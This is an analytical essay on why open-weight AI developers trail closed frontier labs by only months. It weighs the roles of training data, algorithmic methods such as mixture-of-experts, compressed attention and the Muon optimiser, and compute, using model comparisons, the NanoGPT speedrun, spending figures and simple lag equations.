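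Patel's expectations have changed since June. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to take over AI research and compress a great deal of progress into a single year, partly by testing which new algorithmic methods make training more efficient. This gives methods a larger role in future progress than the June essay might suggest, but it doesn't contradict Patel's account of past progress.

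### Millidge's comparison of models

Patel infers the importance of data from the lag. Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, had already argued for the importance of data in August 2025 by comparing the models themselves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls Millidge's argument the best its author knows of for the view that most software progress comes from data.

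Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data, and proposed counting the two separately. Millidge saw few algorithmic improvements with a massive effect since about 2022. The main ones were reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data. Both depend heavily on the datasets. Millidge considered Muon and finer-grained mixture-of-experts designs minor.

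Millidge's central comparison is between two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Even with unlimited data of the kind used for Llama 2, matching Qwen3 would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Millidge concludes that the difference comes almost entirely from the data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, some of which happened to contain mathematics or code, while Qwen3's larger dataset included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

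Qwen3 and Llama 2 differ in more than the content of their training data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. For two models of the same size, training on eighteen times as many tokens also takes eighteen times as much compute. Alibaba also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Millidge lists as a real algorithmic advance and Meta had not used on Llama 2. The architectures are nearly identical, so architecture can't be the main cause of the difference between the models, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from what the data contains.

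Microsoft's small Phi models are better evidence on that point, because Millidge uses them to show large improvements at a fixed model size and a fixed amount of compute. Microsoft trained them on carefully filtered text and synthetic "textbooks", but it generated the textbooks for the first Phi model with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. As with DistilBERT, the compute counted for the small model doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one.

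Millidge also cites developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, most of it apparently from the big AI developers. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments. Millidge concedes that developers spend significantly more on compute, and guesses that spending on the two is growing at a similar rate. This spending shows that developers consider the data worth buying, but not how much of the progress comes from it.

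Much of the money goes on data for particular tasks, often the same ones that benchmarks measure. Doctors and PhDs write questions and example answers, and engineers build replicas of websites such as Amazon for agents to practise on. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child raised in the jungle. The drilled child will do far better in the exam, even if both are equally gifted. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark covers those. This focus on benchmark tasks is consistent with the shorter lag that *How far behind are open models?* found on public benchmarks, and it makes "data progress" slightly less impressive than it sounds.

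Millidge wrote from experience and offered no detailed measurements. Core methods had hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but Millidge concedes that algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025. Reinforcement learning had started to work, DeepSeek had changed the attention mechanism to save memory, Google had tried a more unusual architecture in Gemma 3n, and Muon was gaining ground on AdamW. DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's K2 models caught up in this later period, and two of these newer methods came from DeepSeek or went into Moonshot's models. Evidence that data dominated from 2022 to 2024 may therefore be less relevant to how these companies caught up.

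Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, but is not fully persuaded. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still measured very fast software progress. Millidge proposed testing the question directly by training old and new recipes on both old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Patel later published a small-scale experiment of this kind, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, in which changing the data helped more than changing the recipe.

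### What a short lag can show

Patel's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the misfit between the lag and the rival explanations. Probability theory makes this exact. The odds between two explanations change by the ratio of the probabilities they give to what people observe:

new odds (data : methods) = old odds × P(lag | data) / P(lag | methods)

Someone who starts out undecided might think that a lag of six to eight months has a 60% probability if data drives progress. If they think the same lag has only a 10% probability when methods drive progress, observing it makes the odds six to one in favour of data. If they think it has a 50% probability, the odds become only 1.2 to one, which barely changes their view. Patel doesn't say how long the lag should be if methods matter most, so the essay gives no reason to prefer 10% to 50% or the reverse.

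Patel used a lag of four months, near the low end of the estimates. If the lag is eight to ten months, as found on private benchmarks, followers have more time to copy methods, and the fifth premise is much less convincing.

The argument also assumes that methods and data reach followers only through the API. Methods also spread through published papers and staff who change employers, and Epoch AI notes that several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Besides buying environments, followers can get data by hiring their own experts or downloading public collections. Even Millidge denies, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), that training on closed models' answers is the primary driver of Chinese developers' progress.

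A further difficulty with the fifth premise is that a model's answers reflect everything that went into the model. Imagine that OpenAI invents a much better optimiser and, with no change in its data, trains a model that solves harder mathematics problems. Moonshot trains on that model's solutions and gains much of the same ability without learning that the optimiser exists. In this case followers would catch up quickly through data, even though a training method produced the original progress.

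DeepSeek did something close to this. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, it used a complex reinforcement learning pipeline to teach R1 to reason, then passed the ability on to small models by fine-tuning them on R1's written solutions. The small models needed only these solutions, but DeepSeek had to run the pipeline first to produce them.

Patel's conclusion combines the claim that followers catch up by obtaining data with the claim that data drives progress at the frontier. Either could be true without the other. A short lag is some evidence for the first claim, but it supports the second only if followers cannot get the benefits of a method without the method itself.

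The premises leave out compute. Patel contrasts data with methods, but followers can't get chips through an API either, and open-weight developers have far fewer of them. By the logic of the fifth premise, this should count against compute as well. The wider essay suggests how a follower could manage with less compute: developers spend much of theirs finding good data, and a follower can skip part of that search. If a leader's model needed 1,000 attempts to find one correct solution during training, the finished model may produce a similar solution at the first request, so the follower needs only one attempt. On this account, compute still determines how fast the frontier advances, because somebody has to do the original search.

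### What counts as data

How much of the progress data explains depends heavily on what people count as data. Patel classes reinforcement learning as a way of generating synthetic data. Millidge lists it as an algorithmic advance, but adds that it depends on datasets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, counts synthetic data and distillation as data, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an algorithmic change. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, calls synthetic data "arguably the single most useful method" in a researcher's daily work.

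One training task shows why people disagree about what counts as data. Suppose a developer buys an environment in which a model has to fix a software bug. The description of the bug and the tests that check the fix look like data. The rule that turns passed and failed attempts into changes to the parameters is a method. The attempts are text on which the model trains, but generating them takes compute. If the developer doubles the number of attempts and the model improves, the gain could fairly be credited to data, method or compute.

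The February essay also gives an example in which data's share of the progress depends on which other factors are counted. Nanochat, a model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. The essay's rough estimates divide the saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making the software run faster on the chips, and 8 from better data. Because the factors multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for about a third of the whole saving. Data's share rises to 45% if hardware is excluded, and to 56% if faster software is excluded as well.

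Some definitions of software progress also differ in how they treat the amount of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. A developer that buys ten times as many expert examples has made no progress under this definition. Epoch AI counts only the saving in compute, so the same purchase could count as a large gain.

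Patel means different things by "data" depending on the subject. The June essay is largely about expert examples and reinforcement learning. The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* covers neither, and mostly compares ways of filtering the same scrapes of the web. It can support the claim that data mattered in pretraining, but it doesn't show that the data sold by Mercor and Surge mattered.

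The breadth of the definition of data creates a tension between the third premise and the conclusion of the argument about open-weight models. If data includes environments, expert rubrics and a model's own attempts, it quite plausibly drives most progress, but an API customer cannot obtain most of those things. The customer receives answers, but doesn't see the tasks the closed model trained on or the programs that checked its work. If data means only text that a follower can collect, the third premise is true, but data explains less of the progress. Patel's argument works best for worked solutions, which are valuable in training and easy to collect. Followers have to build or buy their environments, and access to a closed model's answers explains little about how they do that.

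## The argument that training methods matter more

Savings from separate training improvements multiply, so a series of them can offset a rival's tenfold advantage in chips. Six improvements that each save a sixth of the compute make training about three times as efficient, and two larger ones that each halve the compute bring the total to about twelve times (1.2⁶ × 2² ≈ 11.9). That is slightly more than the estimated difference in training compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. If followers can pick up enough of these improvements from papers, released models and experienced staff, they can catch up without using any closed model's API.

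Different people hold different parts of this view, and most of them were not answering Patel. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes how the gains multiply. The longest list of individual improvements comes from a LessWrong commenter disputing Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI has collected cases in which methods spread quickly, though it doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

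### Compute multipliers

Amodei calls the compute-efficiency gain from such an improvement its "compute multiplier". He says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. In 2020, a paper by his team put the total gain at 1.68-fold a year. By 2025 he guessed it was about fourfold a year, apparently also counting better use of hardware.

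By this reckoning, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was not unusually cheap to train. It came about a year after the American models it resembled were developed, which accounts for up to a fourfold drop in cost. Amodei thought it was also weaker than those models, which accounts for about another factor of two. A training cost eight times lower would therefore be on trend. The calculation does not include API access, and Amodei takes no position on whether DeepSeek trained on closed models' answers. He had an interest in the result, because he argues in the essay for strict controls on chip exports to China, and that case is easier to make if DeepSeek's efficiency was ordinary.

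Byrnes finds a fourfold gain each year hard to believe, since it would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity and then buys more chips. Usage drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another, and engineers bring it back to 60% with better programming. That is a gain of 1.5 times, but it is counted twice if the new chips are also counted as extra compute. Published figures are consistent with this suspicion. In a handful of well-documented large training runs from 2019 to 2025, developers used between 30% and 55% of peak capacity, with no steady rise. Byrnes also points out that some of Amodei's multipliers may be improvements in data. Fourfold a year is therefore closer to an upper limit on the gain from methods than a measurement of it.

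### Mixture-of-experts layers

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. In the attention step, a token draws on the tokens before it. In the feed-forward step, the model processes each token separately, using most of its parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single large feed-forward step with many smaller ones, the experts. For each token x, a small router scores all the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

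y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, plus one that it always uses. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, which estimates that about 50 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, each token then takes about 1/56 of the compute it would take with all parameters active.

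The real gain is much smaller than 56-fold, because a model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would perform better. At equal performance, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain at about twofold, or perhaps threefold with DeepSeek's refinements. One of these refinements addresses a common failure, where the router sends most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and their chips sit idle. DeepSeek adds an adjustable number to each expert's score and lowers that number when the expert gets too many tokens.

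NVIDIA reports that frontier pretraining has converged on this design. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. As the arithmetic per token falls, this communication increasingly limits the speed of training.

### Compressed attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly saves memory. In ordinary attention, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. To write a new token, it compares a "query" with all the earlier keys to decide which tokens matter, then takes a weighted mix of their values. Many "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. The software keeps all of these in memory to avoid recomputing them, so memory use grows with every token.

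DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, so an ordinary design with keys and values of 128 numbers each would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. A 2019 method saved memory by making all the heads share one set of keys and values, but it made the model worse. With MLA, the model instead learns to compress the information for all the heads into one short list of numbers, then computes each head's own keys and values from that list. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, about 57 times fewer than the ordinary design.

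Nobody has convincingly converted this saving into a compute multiplier. Byrnes considers MLA and similar methods very important because they make long texts practical, but he knows of no figure for their effect on training. More efficient generation should also make reinforcement learning more efficient.

Moonshot has measured the effect of one of its own architectural changes more directly. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total with equal weight. Moonshot's "Attention Residuals" instead let each layer give different weights to the outputs of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched an ordinary one with 20% less training compute, a multiplier of 1.25. If that held for Kimi K3, the other changes behind its 2.5-fold gain over Kimi K2, including better data, together contributed a factor of two.

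### Muon

A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each step of training, the optimiser calculates changes to add to each of these matrices. The changes are usually large in a few directions and tiny in many others. The Muon optimiser makes them about equally large in every direction, so the model also learns from the directions where the changes would have been tiny.

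In mathematical terms, any matrix G can be written as U S Vᵀ, where U and Vᵀ hold the directions and S holds their strengths. Muon replaces G with roughly U Vᵀ, which drops the strengths. Computing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and applies a short formula five times. For each strength s, the formula amounts to

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction that starts with strength 0.1 reaches 0.71 after five rounds, and one that starts ten times weaker, at 0.01, reaches 0.70.

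Muon's developers found that it needed about a third fewer tokens than Adam, the usual kind of optimiser, to reach the same result, and added less than 2% to the training time. That is a multiplier of about 1.5, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, which reproduces the project's own description. The LessWrong commenter puts it at about two. Muon came out in October 2024, and within a year Moonshot had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, without any sudden jumps in the error. Moonshot didn't need access to anyone's API to do this, because the developers had published the code.

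### What a badly set learning rate costs

Hyperparameters can matter as much as any invention. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter that starts one unit from its best value, and the error is the square of that distance. With a learning rate of η, each training step multiplies the distance by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.05, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance, and 44 steps bring the parameter within 0.01 of its best value. At η = 0.005, this takes 459 steps. Each step uses the same amount of compute, so a learning rate ten times too low wastes about 90% of the compute. If η is above 1, each step overshoots so far that the parameter ends up further from its best value than before, and training never succeeds.

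Real models have billions of parameters, and nobody can calculate the best setting in advance. Developers find it by running trials, which are expensive for large models. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of data they trained on. The work that produced the Chinchilla scaling law corrected this costly mistake. Byrnes suggests the correction took so long partly because finding the error required many very large training runs.

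Patel's own evidence is also sensitive to such settings. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a 3.7-fold gain from six years of public training recipes, but warned that results probably depend heavily on the exact peak learning rate. A poorly tuned recipe would make training methods look less important than they are.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The clearest record of how gains from better training methods accumulate comes from a public contest. Contestants race to train a language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its average prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, the level of a small GPT-2. They may change almost anything except the stream of text the model trains on. The baseline run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes.

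A better learning rate and a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text first cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and Muon then cut it to 24.9. By early 2025 the record was three minutes, and the model needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion at the start. It reached the same level with about fourteen times less data, although Patel sees little sign that models have learned to do more with the same data. Part of that gain only made up for a weak starting point, which fits Byrnes's general point about early, hastily built software.

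Progress continued even after the contest seemed to have run out of easy gains. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gives the full list of records, in which 74 improvements from January 2025 onwards cut the time from 214 seconds to 68. This made training about three times as fast, although about three quarters of the improvements saved less than 2% each. By then, training was forty times as fast as in May 2024.

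The latest record is different because it came partly from data, even though the contest is about methods. In October 2026 Brunborg made the largest single improvement, cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a lookup table built from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table lists the tokens that followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The method is clever and uses processors that had been mostly idle, but it works because the table covers far more text than the model trains on.

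Small-scale gains don't always carry over to larger models. When the contest's organisers applied their October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the large version of GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233. The baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much, while that month's records for the small model were about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. The contest also rewards code that suits eight particular chips, which saves time but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of arithmetic.

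Finding these improvements takes far more compute than using them. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the contest in which only the optimiser, its schedules, the starting values and some hyperparameters may change. AI agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to cut the training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. Anyone can now copy those settings for free. Open-weight models can do this kind of search too. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from August 2026, Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps, although Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726.

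### Forty innovations and a disputed comparison

The LessWrong commenter objected that Byrnes relied on Gundlach and colleagues' tests of only six innovations, when the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed many that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used, including MLA, Muon, finer-grained experts, predicting several tokens at once, rephrasing training text with a language model, and a reinforcement learning method that needs no second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. One of the researchers behind the tests agreed that MLA, Muon and reinforcement learning were important, and explained that their study stopped in 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate somewhat in response.

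The list shows how much the tests left out, but almost none of its entries has a measured gain and some of them overlap, so multiplying forty guesses together would not give a reliable total. Rephrasing training text is also an improvement in data by most definitions.

To show that methods could produce a large gain, the commenter compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the ending that best continues a short description of an everyday scene. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023. None of the three used distillation or data written to resemble the benchmark.

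But their training data did differ. Gopher's dataset included about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly twenty times as much as in the Pile, the public dataset used to train the other two families. It also included a large collection of news articles. Byrnes replied that the books might explain the whole gain. Books could well help with a test about how a story continues. DeepMind's training methods might also have been better, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the methods from that of the data.

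Neither explanation supports the argument that methods let followers catch up. If the gain came from books, it is evidence that data matters. If it came from DeepMind's methods, two capable teams still lacked those methods two years later, so methods spread far too slowly to explain how quickly followers catch up.

### How methods reach followers

Followers can't get methods from an API, so their most direct source is released weights. Running a model requires knowing how its parts connect, so anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 can see how many experts it has and how MLA compresses its memory. Moonshot adopted MLA for Kimi K2 and increased the number of experts to 384. Weights don't reveal the optimiser, the learning rate or the training data.

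AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports stronger claims from people in the industry. They say Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek-V3 and Z.ai built GLM-5 on a later version. One person said that months of in-house experiments could still produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The newsletter treats these claims as unverified and notes that Moonshot trained K2.5 from its own K2 model, on about 15 trillion further tokens. The same people attribute most of the remaining catch-up to purchased training data, a view closer to Patel's than to Amodei's.

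Papers and public code supply much of the information that released weights leave out. Moonshot published two of Kimi K3's architectural changes, with code, before it released the model. Many of the latest improvements in Nanochat, the cheap GPT-2 equivalent, also came from the speedrun contest's public code, according to Nanochat's developer, Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026).

However, most of the recent publications in these examples come from followers and hobbyists. Moonshot can learn from a DeepSeek paper, but the paper doesn't show either company what OpenAI is doing. Closed developers' methods have to spread through people who know them or be reconstructed by others.

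Researchers change jobs and talk to one another. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral. This probably helps the Chinese companies less, because most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay is likely one reason, since junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Reconstruction means working out a method from what its inventor has made public. It can be quick, partly because competitors know where to put their effort once they know that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

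The second case is especially relevant to Patel's argument because, as Amodei notes, OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not the reasoning behind them, so a customer could not collect that reasoning and train on it. DeepSeek had to find its own way of teaching a model to reason. But it did so at a time when, according to Amodei, companies were spending so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, provided the developer already had a strong pretrained model. Amodei expected followers to find it harder once everyone was spending far more.

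These cases suggest how long a follower might need to copy an important method. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months even if the follower knows exactly what to do, and working out the method takes additional time. A lag of six to eight months is therefore roughly what we would expect if methods drove progress, so it gives little reason to favour data as the explanation. However, two successes are a small and favourable sample. DeepSeek took far longer to match GPT-4, and Gopher's advantage lasted longer still.

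### What copying cannot explain

MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy finished recipes. Some of these experiments may test data, or adapt copied methods to different chips and model sizes. Even so, knowing about a method evidently doesn't save a follower most of the compute needed to make it work.

Leaders also copy methods from followers. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency gains that they had not already found, and to use the savings to train better models. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Some methods favour the side with more compute, because they save more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. To keep up through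 methods alone, followers would need improvements that the leaders lack. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for risky ideas that save compute, and MLA may have come from such a search. But leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries, and Epoch AI expects them to find more improvements.

Followers can use methods that did not exist when the leader trained its model, but this advantage is too small to explain the recent cases. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, the compute needed would have halved in the half-year between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, which includes better data, it would have fallen by a factor of about three, but the estimated difference in compute between the two models was a factor of eleven.

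That estimate may be too high, and Moonshot may have had methods that OpenAI lacked, though outsiders can't check this. But even if the true difference was half as large, ordinary progress in methods would leave a factor of about two or three unexplained.

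## The argument that computing power sets the gap

A developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might be less than a year behind them. Leading developers have increased the compute used to train their language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better data and methods also get more out of each operation. Counting both gains, a leading developer had roughly a tenth of its current effective compute some months earlier. If so, the shortage of chips may by itself account for most of the lag, and the catch-up is less surprising than Patel assumes.

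Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, argues that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Greater efficiency helps companies with less compute, but Ho thinks it probably isn't enough to make up for having ten times less.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

Ho considers three ways a follower could catch up. It could develop better methods and data faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' inventions, or train on the outputs of their models. Each of these can close the gap only if it helps followers more than it helps leaders.

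A shortage of chips does encourage followers to invent more efficient methods. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese developers with cutting the calculations in the attention step about tenfold because they could not simply use more chips. But attention accounts for most of the calculations only when texts are very long, so this doesn't cut the computing needed for training tenfold. Moonshot's reported 2.5-fold efficiency gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 took about a year, which is slower than the fourfold or tenfold a year that Amodei and Epoch AI estimate for the field as a whole, although Moonshot's figure may leave out some gains from post-training.

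The biggest inventions have come from companies with plenty of compute. Ho's examples are modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which Google and OpenAI developed.

Leaders may also copy faster than followers. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1, while DeepSeek took about four months to release R1. Ho also cites an economic study that found a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of compute efficiency, but so small an effect gives no reason to think that copying could offset a tenfold shortage of computing power.

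Training on a rival's outputs is different, because the company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from. Ho guesses that it could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. Overall, Ho expects followers to narrow the gap several-fold without closing it, but doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models that would let them catch up fully. Ho and Patel agree that access to closed models' answers helps followers, but disagree about how much of the remaining gap comes from chips.

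### How much less compute followers have

Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for individual models and grades its confidence in each. The estimate for o1 comes from Ho's essay and is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training.

| Model | Weights | Release | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | closed | December 2024 | 142.8 | 4 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
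| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | open | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely |
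| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | April 2026 | none | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | likely |

The most reliable comparison is between the updated DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since neither compute estimate is speculative. DeepSeek's model matched Claude's score three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch gives no compute estimates for leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

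The table also shows that compute alone doesn't determine a model's score. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower. It also scored lower than GPT-5, which used far less compute. Ho suspects Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. DeepSeek gained about four ECI points between May and December 2025 with almost no increase in training compute, so better data or methods must account for most of the gain.

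These comparisons match models by score, and the closed model in each pair is older. By the time the follower reaches the same score, the leader has usually moved on to larger training runs, so the companies' training compute differs by more on that date than the matched models' does. GPT-5 used eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. If OpenAI's training compute had grown at a rate of fourfold per year after GPT-5, it would have been about 22 times that of Kimi K2.5 when Moonshot released that model.

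Company spending also suggests a ratio above ten. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training at about $5 billion in 2024. That is about 23 times the $216 million Z.ai spent and 35 times the $141 million MiniMax spent over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. Final training runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's total, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. On those runs alone, OpenAI spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai and 15 times as much as MiniMax.

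MiniMax's larger share seems to fit the idea that followers can skip some experiments, but it falls to about 12% without the Hailuo video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. The figures also measure spending, not computation, and experiments tend to do less arithmetic per chip-hour than final runs.

Counting chips gives a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips and Anthropic 1.2 million, but it does not yet cover Chinese developers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. However, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out that AI adoption started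 later in China, so Chinese developers can use more of their chips for training. A tenfold gap in training compute is therefore plausible, but probably an underestimate.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the effect of compute statistically. They gathered the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. They then fitted the equation

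ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the residual covers whatever is particular to one model.

Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. An otherwise equal follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would score about 64% where the leader scores 80%. At the frontier, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in their last. That growth alone is enough to account for the whole improvement in score.

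The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's guess and looks too high. At about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. But the conclusion still holds with a much lower figure. If Grok 4's compute is used instead, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2 on the equation's scale, compared with a total improvement of 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute remained dominant when they left out all the estimates from that source.

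Leaving out reasoning models is a more serious limit. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, including o1, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. DeepSeek-R1 and the models that followed it are reasoning models, so the study mostly describes the years before the recent catch-up.

Below the frontier, developers varied far more in efficiency. Microsoft, which makes the Phi models, got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimate for OpenAI is higher than DeepSeek's but very imprecise, so the regression provides no evidence that DeepSeek had an unusual efficiency advantage over OpenAI in this period. The regression also doesn't separate data from methods, because its "secret sauce" includes good datasets and stronger models used as teachers.

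Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, with those at the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date. Given that much variation, a tenfold difference in compute between two models with similar scores is not extraordinary, especially when one of them is the best of many open-weight models.

### The lag that compute alone predicts

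If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and software progress triples the value of each operation every year, the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same data and methods but a tenth of the compute would then lag the leader by slightly less than a year.

If new data and methods take time to reach the follower, it also lacks the software progress made during the delay. Write K for the compute ratio, d for the delay in years, and c and s for the yearly growth factors of compute and software. The follower's total shortfall is then K × sᵈ. The lag L, in years, is the time the leader needs to grow by that factor, so (c × s)ᴸ = K × sᵈ. Taking logarithms gives

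L = (ln K + d ln s) / (ln c + ln s)

With K = 10, c = 4 and no delay, the predicted lag is about 11 months if s = 3 and 7.5 months if s = 10. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is s = 10, while Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress is equivalent to roughly 3.5-fold a year. Raising c to 5, Epoch's central estimate, shortens the lag only slightly, to about 10 months if s = 3 and 7 months if s = 10.

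If the actual lag is shorter than predicted, followers must have some source of efficiency that leaders lack. The next table gives the size of this extra efficiency, K × sᵈ / (c × s)ᴸ, for several lags, with K = 10 and c = 4.

| Actual lag | s = 3, no delay | s = 10, no delay | s = 3, three-month delay | s = 10, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 6 months | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
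| 8 months | 1.9 | none | 2.5 | 1.5 |
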